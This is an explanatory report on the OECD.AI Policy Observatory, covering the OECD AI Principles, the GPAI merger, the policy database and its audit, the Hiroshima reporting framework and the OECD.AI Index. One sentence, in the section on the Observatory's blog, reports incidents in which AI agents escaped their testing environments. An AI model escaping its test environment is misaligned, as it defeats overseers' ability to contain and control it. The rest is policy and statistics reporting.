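# The OECD.AI Policy Observatory and how it tracks the OECD AI Principles

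## The OECD AI Principles, the Observatory and the bodies behind it

The OECD.AI Policy Observatory (the Observatory, or OECD.AI) is a public website where the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gathers information about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The OECD opened it in February 2020 to help governments carry out the ten OECD AI Principles, which it had adopted nine months earlier. Visitors can look up a country's AI laws and strategies, compare national statistics on AI, or search news reports of harm involving AI systems.

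The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. It dates from 1961 and has 38 member countries, most of them high-income democracies, which use it to compare policies, produce statistics and agree on common standards.

### What governments agreed to

The Principles are the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the organisation's governing Council adopted at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019. The Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Unlike the Council's Decisions, Recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that sign one make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. Countries outside the OECD can also sign, and all signatories are called "adherents".

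Five of the ten principles are values for everyone with a stake in AI, and above all for "AI actors", the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate it:

- 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- 1.2 The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. AI actors should respect these throughout a system's life and keep humans able to oversee it.
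- 1.3 Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge the result.
- 1.4 Robustness, security and safety. A system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override it or shut it down.
- 1.5 Accountability. AI actors should answer for their systems, keep track of the data and decisions behind them, and manage risks at every stage.

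The other five are recommendations to governments:

- 2.1 Invest in AI research and development, including open tools and datasets.
- 2.2 Build up what AI depends on, such as data, computing power and networks, and make access to it inclusive.
- 2.3 Adapt laws and policies so that developers can test and deploy trustworthy AI, and make the rules of different countries work together.
- 2.4 Teach people the skills they need and support workers whom AI displaces.
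- 2.5 Co-operate internationally, including on technical standards and on ways of measuring AI.

Much of the wording is open to interpretation. AI actors should explain a system's outputs "where feasible and useful", and many of the duties on governments apply only "as appropriate". This probably made agreement easier, but it makes checking harder, because the text sets no threshold for meeting a principle. A clause in Recommendation 2.5 does call for governments to develop internationally comparable indicators and gather the evidence they need to assess progress on the Principles. The Observatory is largely the OECD's response to that clause.

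The Principles' scope depends on how the Recommendation defines AI. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can affect physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt once in use. The Council adopted this wording in November 2023, before it revised the rest of the text. It added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition includes generative AI.

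On 3 May 2024 the Council revised the Principles. The principle on human rights now covers misinformation and misuse, and the principle on safety now covers the ability to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The Council also clarified what AI actors should disclose, called for responsible business conduct throughout a system's life, and named environmental sustainability explicitly. It moved the text on traceability and risk management into the accountability principle. It put more emphasis on making governments' rules compatible, because so many governments had begun to make AI policy. The committee in charge must report to the Council on implementation by 2029 and at least every ten years after that.

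The exact number of adherents is unclear because the OECD gives different figures. In May 2019, 42 countries signed, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). In a report to ministers, the OECD (2024) counted all 38 members and eight others at the end of 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU brought the total to 47, which the OECD still gives in its overview of the Principles. But Saudi Arabia signed in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), so the total is at least 48. Elsewhere on its site, the OECD refers to "over 50 countries", which may include countries such as India, Senegal and Serbia that accepted the same principles through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence instead.

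Most of the OECD's 270 instruments in force are non-binding, but the OECD, which writes them, says governments still carry them out to a high degree (OECD, 2025). It attributes this to the evidence behind the instruments, the need for consensus, and follow-up through toolkits and periodic reviews. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the Observatory's blog, argues that governments can adapt non-binding principles to their own conditions and at their own pace.

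Other lawmakers' borrowing from the OECD is better evidence. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the OECD's updated definition of an AI system. In September 2026 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly adopted a draft resolution by the French parliamentarian Marietta Karamanli. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) invites member states to bring their AI strategies and rules into line with the five values. All of this shows that the Principles carry political weight, but a government can borrow a definition and still do little about accountability or safety.

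### A place to compare policies

The OECD launched the Observatory on 26-27 February 2020, at the first meeting of its new network of AI experts. At the launch, Makiko Yamada, a vice-minister in Japan's communications ministry, said that officials arguing over a policy need to cite what other countries do, and that the site would let them look it up. Michael Schoenstein, who headed strategic foresight for Germany, worried that without a shared idea of what AI is, governments cannot tell whether their policies work.

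Audrey Plonk, then the OECD's new head of digital economy policy, told VentureBeat that the organisation could have put its principles "on the shelf". She hoped instead that a small country drafting its first AI strategy would use the Observatory's site to see what others had done and compare itself with its peers. The OECD's founding leaflet, *A platform to share and shape AI policies*, gives the Observatory's purpose as helping countries to "enable, nurture and monitor" trustworthy AI. Helping and monitoring are somewhat in tension, because the governments that supply much of the information are the same ones whose progress it should reveal.

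At its launch the site had four parts: the Principles, policy areas such as jobs and health, trends and data, and a database of national policies that the OECD had built with the European Commission. All four survive in some form. The policy database now holds AI policies from almost 70 countries, by the OECD's count, and the data pages cover subjects such as investment and research output. Later additions include:

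- the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which finds harmful or dangerous events in news reports
- the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire for developers of advanced AI
- the OECD.AI Index, which scores countries on how far they have carried out the Principles
- a catalogue of tools and metrics for people who build or deploy AI
- the AI Policy Toolkit, which helps governments map their policies and find examples from elsewhere.

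The Observatory also has a blog, the AI Wonk. A recent OECD post there, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, is about incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments.

### Who does the work

OECD staff, known as the secretariat, run the site. The Observatory is based in the directorate for science, technology and innovation, but other parts of the organisation contribute because AI policy also affects employment, health, education and many other areas.

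Government delegates oversee the work. The Digital Policy Committee is formally responsible for the Recommendation, and in 2022 it created a Working Party on AI Governance. The working party develops guidance on the Principles, uses the Observatory to exchange information between countries, and works with outside specialists through expert groups. It is abbreviated AIGO, but older documents use that abbreviation for a temporary group of more than 50 experts, whose work in 2018 and 2019 the OECD used to draft the Principles.

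The outside specialists took part through the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), an informal body with people from government, business, academia and civil society. GPAI (2024) lists six expert groups in the network as of mid-2024: data and privacy, the Index, risk and accountability, AI futures, AI incidents, and computing power and climate. These groups advise but cannot approve anything on a government's behalf.

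Most of the money comes from the OECD's core budget for AI, to which every member country contributes. Governments and foundations can add funds for particular projects. Germany, for example, supports a programme on AI and work, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the Index. Companies have contributed data. At the launch, LinkedIn supplied figures on job skills and Microsoft supplied data on research.

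Several of these bodies helped make the Index. According to the OECD, an expert group met eight times over two years to decide what to measure and how. Its members came from the working party and ONE AI, as well as from an OECD working party on digital statistics, the European Commission's research centre, Stanford University, Oxford's business school, Université Paris-Dauphine and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. The McGovern Foundation provided experts for the group and funding for the project. A separate steering group of OECD staff kept the different directorates involved. The methodology and results were presented to the Working Party on AI Governance five times, and the OECD (2026) published the technical paper on 19 February 2026.

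Governments were therefore involved in developing the Index twice, first through working party members in the expert group and then through the working party itself. There are good reasons to involve them, since national officials know where their own data are weak and a government is more likely to act on a measure it has helped to build. But the countries being assessed also had five formal occasions to object to how they would be measured. The OECD says that the Index is not meant as a country ranking and is not an absolute measure of implementation. Both cautions are sensible on statistical grounds alone, but they are also what governments worried about a poor score would want. The OECD's account gives the number of meetings but does not mention any dispute or change that came out of them, so it does not show how much the delegates altered.

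### GPAI and the merger of 2024

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began as a separate initiative in June 2020. Its fifteen founding members were the EU and fourteen countries, including the United States, India, Japan, France and Canada. The OECD concentrated on policy analysis, while GPAI's experts ran applied projects. The OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025) describes this division of labour as "aligned in purpose, but not yet integrated". GPAI took its principles word for word from the OECD's, and the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France.

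That agreement was due to end in December 2023. The members failed to negotiate a new one, so they extended it by six months and set up a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a lasting arrangement. The group offered two options: keep GPAI as it was but move its secretariat out of the OECD, or combine it with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. GPAI's executive council chose the second in March 2024. GPAI's reasons were mostly practical, since one partnership would end duplicated work and do away with "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". It would also be cheaper. Members that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget would owe EUR 20,000 a year, compared with a contribution of EUR 54,000 to the old secretariat.

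The partners announced the merger in New Delhi on 3-4 July 2024. GPAI now has four main bodies:

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers, with senior figures from business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community | Sets the overall direction |
| Plenary | All member governments; other groups attend as observers without a vote | Meets twice a year, approves the work programme and reports, decides on new members |
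| Steering Group | Some of the member governments, plus outside groups and the three centres | Prepares proposals between Plenary meetings but takes no decisions |
| Expert Community | More than 500 specialists, from ONE AI and the old GPAI | Advises and carries out projects in working groups |

The three centres, in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, belong to the Expert Community, test ideas in practice and are funded by their own governments. In May 2025 the Tokyo centre brought together more than 170 people to design projects on topics such as open-source AI and multilingual AI. The centres and other experts can also work outside the official programme, but they must publish that work under a separate, affiliated brand. Member governments have three weeks to comment on each proposal for such work.

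Official reports go through more review. The secretariat drafts an outline with the experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary. It then writes the full text, which the Plenary must approve by consensus before publication. Databases have a lighter procedure. The Plenary comments on the design before the launch, and afterwards the secretariat keeps the contents up to date. A single government can therefore hold up a report, but it has much less control over what appears in a news monitor from week to week.

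At the merger, the partnership's members were the EU and 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the number of countries to 46. Membership overlaps only partly with adherence to the Principles. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine have signed the Recommendation but are not in the membership list in the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

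The Council welcomed the two newcomers in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the day after the Index paper came out. Several of the ministers' priorities in the meeting's statement (GPAI, 2026) directly concern the Observatory's evidence. The ministers wanted wider tracking of public policy, new live data on computing capacity and investment, and more developers taking part in the Hiroshima reporting framework. They also asked for further analysis of AI agents and work on AI in agriculture.

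China did not sign the Recommendation in 2019 and is not a member of GPAI, although Karamanli places it with the United States, ahead of Europe, in AI investment, computing capacity and advanced models. Without China, GPAI can hardly claim to speak for the countries shaping the technology. GPAI's reply is that membership is open. A country may apply at any time if it adheres to the Recommendation, has a record of promoting responsible AI grounded in human rights, can nominate qualified experts and pays the fee. Saudi Arabia signed the Recommendation in 2025 and joined GPAI eight months later.

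This is a weak answer to the objection about China. Existing members decide on applications by consensus, so any one of them, including the United States, could block a Chinese bid. China would also first have to endorse a text built around democratic values. Looser ties are more realistic. The Plenary can invite outside countries as observers, and in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. China's absence limits the Observatory as a source of information less than it limits the Principles as a commitment, because the Observatory's data can cover countries that have not signed anything. In January 2024 its policy database covered 70 jurisdictions, while the Principles had fewer than 50 adherents.

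## What governments and developers report about themselves

### The policy database

The Observatory's policy database lists what governments have done about AI. Each entry covers one policy initiative, such as a national strategy, a law, a funding programme or a new public body. The old version, *National AI policies & strategies* (OECD, 2021), still credited both the OECD and the European Commission in March 2025. The OECD redesigned the database in July 2025, and *Introducing GAIIN* (Price, 2025) announced its new name, the Global AI Initiatives Navigator. The OECD has since renamed it the OECD.AI Policy Navigator.

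Most entries start with a survey in which OECD staff ask each government's national contact point to report what the country is doing. International organisations send in their own initiatives. OECD analysts add some entries and update others, and visitors to the site can point out anything missing. But Aaronson (2022) pointed out in *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* that national officials decide what their governments submit. The OECD plans a simpler form that will let contact points post new initiatives directly.

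For example, a national contact point added the OECD (2025) entry on the merger with GPAI on 9 July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it the same day. The entry has a title, a field for the name in the original language (which holds another English headline) and a paragraph describing the partnership. It also has a category ("Intergovernmental or supranational"), a status ("Active"), a start year (2024) and a label for legal force ("Non-binding"). The fields for participating organisations, participating countries and target sectors are empty, even though the description includes the names of both organisations and the number of members (44). The entry has no information about the partnership's budget or results. Some other entries also have a field for the OECD AI Principles that an initiative serves.

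The database also has an entry on itself, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025). An analyst updated the entry on 25 December 2025, but its overview field still read "To be determined". Both entries are about the OECD's own work, so their missing details should have been the easiest to fill in.

The collection has more than doubled since 2021, when *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) reported over 620 policies from more than 60 countries and the EU. It held 814 initiatives from 62 governments in August 2022, and over 1,000 from 69 countries and territories and the EU in March 2025. The OECD now reports over 1,300 from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. The latest count of contributors includes international organisations, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

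The totals are also a poor measure of how active each country is. OECD staff told Aaronson that some contact points report everything their governments do and others report less. In her 2022 count, Turkey had as many initiatives as Germany (32 each) and Colombia had more than Japan (29 against 23). Only Egypt and Argentina listed their part in UNESCO's work on an AI ethics agreement, although many other countries took part, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a government has done nothing.

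The OECD has used the database mainly to describe and compare policies. Its 2021 report on implementing the Principles collected good practices and lessons for each of the five recommendations to governments. Galindo and colleagues, writing for the OECD the same year, found that some countries gave the work to an existing ministry, others created a new AI office, and many set up expert councils or ethics bodies. All 21 countries in their comparison of target sectors prioritised health care. They found no comprehensive method for comparing public spending on AI research across countries, so the database could show that governments were funding research but not how much. The OECD reviewed policies again in a 2023 report, using entries submitted up to May of that year.

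### Aaronson's audit

These reports could establish that governments were busy. Susan Aaronson, who studies data governance at George Washington University, wanted to know whether governments had checked that any of it worked. The final version of her study, Aaronson (2023), in *Building Trust in AI*, asked four questions:

- What are governments doing to advance AI and trustworthy AI?
- Do they evaluate or report on what they do?
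- Are the evaluations useful, credible and independent?
- Has the OECD used them to work out best practice?

Aaronson and a research assistant, Emily Tyler, sorted every initiative in the database as of August 2022 by type. Aaronson made her own categories because the site's were not clearly defined and some initiatives fitted several. She then compared the entries with information from the countries themselves. For the second question, she separated evaluations, which examine whether a programme has met its objectives, from reports, which describe a programme or a problem.

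Of the 814 entries, 30 were blank and four were duplicates. Strategies were the largest group, with 174 entries, followed by 134 funded programmes and 82 new government bodies. Most aimed to build up AI at home. Governments described 48 initiatives as evaluated, and Aaronson followed up each claim:

| What Aaronson found | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| An evaluation with a stated method | 4 |
| A document labelled as an evaluation, with no method | 3 |
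| No link to any evaluation | 27 |
| A report instead of an evaluation | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government site without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document she could not translate | 1 |

The four evaluations amount to 0.49% of the 814 entries, and leaving out blank and duplicate entries barely changes that figure. Aaronson judged the evaluations useful and credible but not fully independent. She found no public sign that the OECD had used them, though she acknowledged that it might have discussed them privately.

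When she compared the entries with national sources, she also found that some links did not work, and in some cases she could find no evidence of an action that a government had reported, such as a public consultation. Australia had two entries for AI doctoral scholarships, one of which was not on the government's own list of initiatives. Some programmes were much older than current AI policy. Italy listed a supercomputing centre with a start date of 1969, and Belgium listed a nanoelectronics institute from 1984.

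Aaronson also found that only 41 initiatives, about 5%, had words such as "trustworthy", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in their titles. She took this as a sign that few were directly about trust in AI. This finding is much weaker than the one on evaluations, because titles are a poor guide to content. She acknowledged that the search missed a US guide on products with surveillance capabilities and an Australian paper on human rights.

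In comments on an early draft, the OECD said that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too soon to evaluate them. Staff added that they encourage countries to evaluate their own programmes and plan which data they will need. They attributed outdated entries to the number of agencies involved, since a contact point may not know what all of them are doing. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes had begun decades earlier, so governments had had years to develop a way to evaluate them.

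In 2022, the OECD had the better argument about timing. A few old programmes do not show that governments were slow to evaluate the many new ones, and a supercomputing centre from 1969 was hardly an AI policy for most of its existence. But programmes from 2019 or 2020 are now six or seven years old, so newness no longer explains why they lack evaluations. Newness also never explained why governments described 27 initiatives as evaluated without linking to an evaluation.

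The 0.49% measures what a visitor could find through the database, which is probably less than governments had done. Canada, for instance, had evaluated its national AI strategy in 2020, according to Aaronson's earlier paper. Governments may have had other evaluations that they never linked, but those would be little help to anyone using the site to choose a policy.

This matters for the OECD's newer AI Policy Toolkit, which offers existing policies as examples. The toolkit draws on initiatives from more than 80 countries, according to *Projects*, a web page by an OECD.AI contributor. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes it as non-prescriptive, with an AI search tool that finds relevant examples. A search for relevant policies will not show which ones worked unless somebody has evaluated them, but relevance is a reasonable place to start, particularly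 for a small country writing its first strategy.

### Developers' own accounts

The database covers public policy, so it reveals little about whether companies follow the five values in the Principles. The Observatory's main source on companies is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which grew out of a process on generative AI that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That December, G7 ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct that builds on the OECD AI Principles and sets out 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire about how developers apply the code and opened it on 7 February 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

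The original questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes, which covered how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems, informs users, assigns responsibility, labels AI-generated content, invests in safety research and promotes wider benefits. Only organisations based in OECD or GPAI countries, or in other countries that adhere to the Recommendation, can take part, so developers based in China cannot.

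The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the reporting procedure. An organisation answers every question and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links open, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", which it says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

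The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for giving inaccurate information or for acting inconsistently with its report. Its staff do not verify the substance of the reports, so they would probably have to learn of a false statement from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee. Publication still has some value, because customers and regulators can hold a company to the safety practices it describes under its own name.

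### The first round

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI submitted reports, along with Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu and some small advisory and educational organisations. Many described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers of the most capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

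Other practices varied more. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or other technical markers of AI-generated content. Several participants said writing their reports had been useful because their technical, legal and executive teams had to agree on who was responsible for what.

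The OECD (2025) announced in a press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". That claim goes beyond the developers' reports, which only describe such steps. The OECD had not checked whether the steps had made any system more secure.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is an outside review of the first round by researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two US research organisations. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, receiving 110 responses, and interviewed some of the people who had designed or used the framework.

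They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a single model. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Most answers were also hard to verify, partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. Organisations often did not separate what they already did from what they planned, and those that described safety tests rarely gave results such as error rates. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and relied on links to their own documents, which they can later change.

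Participants strongly opposed one possible remedy, ranking the reports, because they argued it could punish honesty and put others off taking part. That is a serious worry in a voluntary scheme, where a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. But Bogen and colleagues point out that if readers cannot tell strong practices from weak ones, reporting does little for a careful company's reputation. They also note that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps. The OECD has since moved toward clearer questions, which would make comparison easier without requiring it to publish a score.

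### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one carries it out. Model developers, application developers and companies that only deploy AI can each focus on the questions relevant to them. The OECD simplified the form for small businesses and added questions about AI agents, which can do tasks with little human direction.

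The new version also links to the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI. Organisations can refer to tools in the Catalogue that they already use and contribute new ones. GPAI plans to expand the Catalogue through a call for open-source tools. The link could make reports more concrete, since organisations could name specific tests rather than make a general promise to test, but readers would still need the results to judge a system.

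More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in all of 2025. Four more had appeared by late November, when the OECD list included fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged. Amazon, which had reported in 2025, had not yet filed under the new version, and neither had the French developer Mistral AI. The next OECD analysis will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027, so they could still be included. Meta had not pledged and does not appear in the list for either year.

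The mix of organisations also changed. Nine of the 31 reports came from France, which had supplied none in 2025 and held the G7 presidency when version 2.0 came out. Japan, where the Hiroshima process began, had supplied nine of the 25 in 2025. Who reports may therefore depend partly on which government is promoting the framework, so it is risky to treat a change between the two rounds as an industry trend.

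The clearest results so far concern agents. On 1 December 2026 the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reported that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Twenty of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, and 16 explained how they account for agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach and the other systems it connects to. This gap matters because much of the danger from an agent depends on what it can access. One of the eight was a micro-enterprise, so assessing the whole system does not require a large safety team.

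Version 2.0 makes such counts possible, but they give every organisation equal weight. The 31 organisations include Anthropic and OpenAI, several consultancies and a Korean preparatory school, so "eight of 26" is not an estimate of how much of the world's agent use gets a full risk assessment. A ticked box also shows only that an organisation reports a practice. To make the answers easier to trust, Bogen and colleagues had proposed that each report state which parts an independent auditor had checked, when, and what the auditor found.

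## Statistics on national AI activity and the OECD.AI Index

Governments and developers decide what goes into the policy database and the Hiroshima reports. The Observatory's live data, shown in charts on investment, research, computing power and skills, come mostly from outside organisations that collect them for their own purposes. This makes the figures harder for a government to influence, but the totals still depend heavily on the choice of which companies, papers and people to count as AI.

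### Venture capital

Venture capital (VC) is money that investors put into young private companies in return for part-ownership. The Observatory gets its VC figures from Preqin, a British firm that tracks private investment. The OECD's *Preqin data* defines an AI start-up as a private company that develops all or part of an AI system or whose products rely significantly on one. The OECD finds these companies through Preqin's categories and an automated search of company descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", "neural network" and "autonomous vehicles". The OECD leaves out mergers and sales of existing shares because that money does not go to the start-up.

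AI companies received USD 258.7 billion in venture capital (VC) in 2025, or 61% of all VC worldwide, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. About 75% of this money went to companies in the United States, 6% to the EU and 5% to China. AI's share of VC had doubled since 2022, but the amount was barely higher than the USD 257.3 billion invested in 2021. The share rose so much partly because investors put much less into other companies. Total VC fell from over USD 800 billion in 2021 to USD 427.1 billion in 2025.

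A few deals can also change a country's figure. In 2025, three deals made up about half of the UK's total. The keyword search can miss companies. The published terms for generative AI include "stable diffusion" and "chat gpt" but not "large language model", so the OECD's figure of USD 35.3 billion for generative AI in 2025 is probably too low.

The main omission from venture capital (VC) data is what governments and established companies spend on their own AI. An experimental OECD estimate puts AI-related investment in the EU at up to EUR 294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times global VC investment in AI that year. VC data are therefore a reasonable guide to where start-ups raise money, but they understate AI activity in countries that develop most of their AI inside large firms or public laboratories.

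### Research papers

For research, the Observatory uses OpenAlex, a free database of more than 245 million publications. The OECD's *OpenAlex* explains how a paper comes to count as AI research:

1. OpenAlex automatically tags each publication with subjects from a list of about 65,000.
2. The OECD keeps a paper if one of its tags belongs to the field "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning".
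3. Papers on computer vision, speech recognition or natural language processing count only if they also belong to one of those two fields. The OECD therefore calls its results conservative.
4. The OECD assigns each paper to countries according to where its authors work. In the fractional count, a paper with four authors at American institutions, one in China and one in France adds four-sixths of a paper to the US total and one-sixth to each of the others.

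The fourth step loses the most information. OpenAlex lists the authors' institutions for only about 51% of AI papers, so the national totals leave out much of the research. If the gaps are larger for some countries than for others, they also distort comparisons between countries.

The OECD also grades papers by citations. It divides a paper's citations by the number of years from its publication to the coming year, and rates a result of up to 0.828 as "low" quality and anything above 0.946 as "high". These cut-offs are so close that a single citation can move a paper from low to high. In 2026, for example, a paper from 2023 scores 0.75 with three citations and 1.0 with four. The OECD acknowledges that citations are an imperfect measure, and the grade indicates almost nothing about the quality of papers with few citations.

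OpenAlex also leaves out unpublished work, which includes much of the research inside AI companies. The number of papers in it dropped in 2024, mainly because of changes in how it obtained and processed data, so a country's apparent decline that year may not reflect a real drop in research.

### Computing power and skills

The Index's indicator for computing power counts large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train AI. Levashenko, Girich and colleagues (2026) at the Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research institute, describe the method in *Cost of data exchange, search market* and apply it to Russia. The data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The calculation converts the power of every confirmed cluster in operation by the end of 2024 into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, then divides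 the national total by the population aged 15 to 64.

Switzerland came first, with 2,943 H100 equivalents per million people of working age. The UK had 10.9, and 17 of the OECD's 38 members had no confirmed cluster. The 270-fold gap between Switzerland and the UK seems implausible, given that the UK shares first place in the Index for AI research. Some British clusters were probably unconfirmed or opened after 2024. The indicator also counts chips in the country where they are located, so it misses computing power that British researchers rent abroad.

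LinkedIn provides data on AI specialists, and the Index includes an indicator for how many such specialists move to a country. The data miss specialists who do not use the site and can overstate the skills of those who do, because members write their own profiles. They are also a poor guide to AI skills among workers in other jobs, such as a nurse who has learned to check an AI system's output but has no reason to mention it on a profile.

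### How the Index combines the data

The OECD.AI Index puts figures like these into a single framework. It has 28 indicators in five components, one for each of the Principles' recommendations to governments. It covers only OECD members. Levashenko and colleagues list some of the indicators: high-quality papers, patent applications, fibre-optic connections, GPU clusters, AI use by public bodies, the inflow of specialists, and whether a country has "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. The index's sources include Preqin, GitHub and the TOP500 list of supercomputers.

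The technical paper (OECD, 2026) describes how the OECD turns the indicators into scores. The OECD makes the data comparable across countries and then fills in missing values. Statisticians usually do this with a figure from an earlier year or from similar countries. This keeps a country in the comparison, but part of its score is then based on an estimate.

The next step puts all the indicators on a common scale, since nobody can add patents to GPUs. For the GPU indicator, the scale runs from 0 for the lowest country to 1 for the highest:

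score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Switzerland therefore gets 1. The lowest value is zero, so the UK gets 10.9 ÷ 2,943, or about 0.004. On this indicator the UK is almost level with countries that have no clusters, because every country's value is divided by Switzerland's, which is very high.

The OECD then weights the indicators and combines them. The choice of weights is partly a judgement about what matters, and other indexes handle it differently. Puerta Pereira compares nine of them in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, written for the Portulans Institute, a research organisation. The consultancy Oxford Insights weights everything equally in its Government AI Readiness Index, while Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool lets users choose their own weights.

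An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Country A is strong in research and country B is strong in skills:

| Invented example | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Research score | 0.90 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Skills score | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Total with 30% on research and 70% on skills | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A leads when the weights are equal, but B leads when the weights shift towards skills and research counts for less than about 43%, even though nothing has changed in either country. The method of combining scores also affects the gap. The table's totals are weighted averages, which let a high score make up for a low one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, penalises uneven results. With equal weights, it would cut A's lead from 0.05 to less than 0.01.

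Robustness checks deal with this problem by recalculating an index with other reasonable choices and seeing which results hold. The OECD ran such checks on its Index, according to *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts (NRAT). The checks are most useful for countries with similar scores, because a small change in the method could reverse their order.

### Results and limits

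The technical paper has results for 2023 and 2024. NRAT reports large differences both between countries and between components. The leaders, as Levashenko and colleagues give them, were:

| Component | Leading country |
|---|---|
| AI research and development | United States and United Kingdom |
| Infrastructure and other conditions for AI | United States |
| Governance and policy | United States |
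| Skills and the labour market | Switzerland |
| International co-operation | Luxembourg |

The United States led or shared the lead in three of the five, but smaller countries can also come first. At least one indicator, on GPU clusters, adjusts for population.

The OECD advises governments to read the results in light of their own circumstances and priorities. This is good advice, but readers will rank the countries anyway. Within weeks of the launch, Levashenko and colleagues named the leading countries and calculated that Russia would come 21st of the 22 countries with confirmed GPU clusters.

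Indicators on the 0-to-1 scale measure implementation relative to other countries, not in absolute terms. A score of 1 means that a country did best in the group, even if the whole group did badly. A country's score can also fall because the leader improved.

For the same reason, scores could shift when the OECD adds countries. It plans to include other adherents and GPAI members once it has comparable data. If a new country had twice Switzerland's GPU capacity per person, every existing score on that indicator would halve. Levashenko and colleagues suggest that China and Singapore could be added. The OECD's plan covers Singapore but not China, which is neither an adherent nor a GPAI member.

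The OECD updates the Index every year and warns that year-to-year changes should be interpreted with care because the indicators and data may change. For example, the drop in OpenAlex's data came in 2024, one of the first two years with results. A government can judge its progress better from the underlying figures, such as its number of GPUs, than from its score.

The Index is also narrower than the OECD once intended. On an earlier page titled *AI Index*, the OECD promised that the index would cover all aspects of the Principles and as many countries as possible, capture AI's environmental impact, and inform the 2024 review of the Principles. The Index came out two years after that review, covers only OECD members, and has components for five of the ten principles. Its design allows the OECD to add indicators as it develops them.

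### Do the indicators measure actual use?

Before the OECD published its index, the economist Levy Yeyati (2025) argued in *Are we ready for AI?* that AI readiness indexes reward formal strategies and patents and overlook countries that use AI without them, particularly in Latin America. Governments may then "invest for the index", for example by publishing a glossy strategy.

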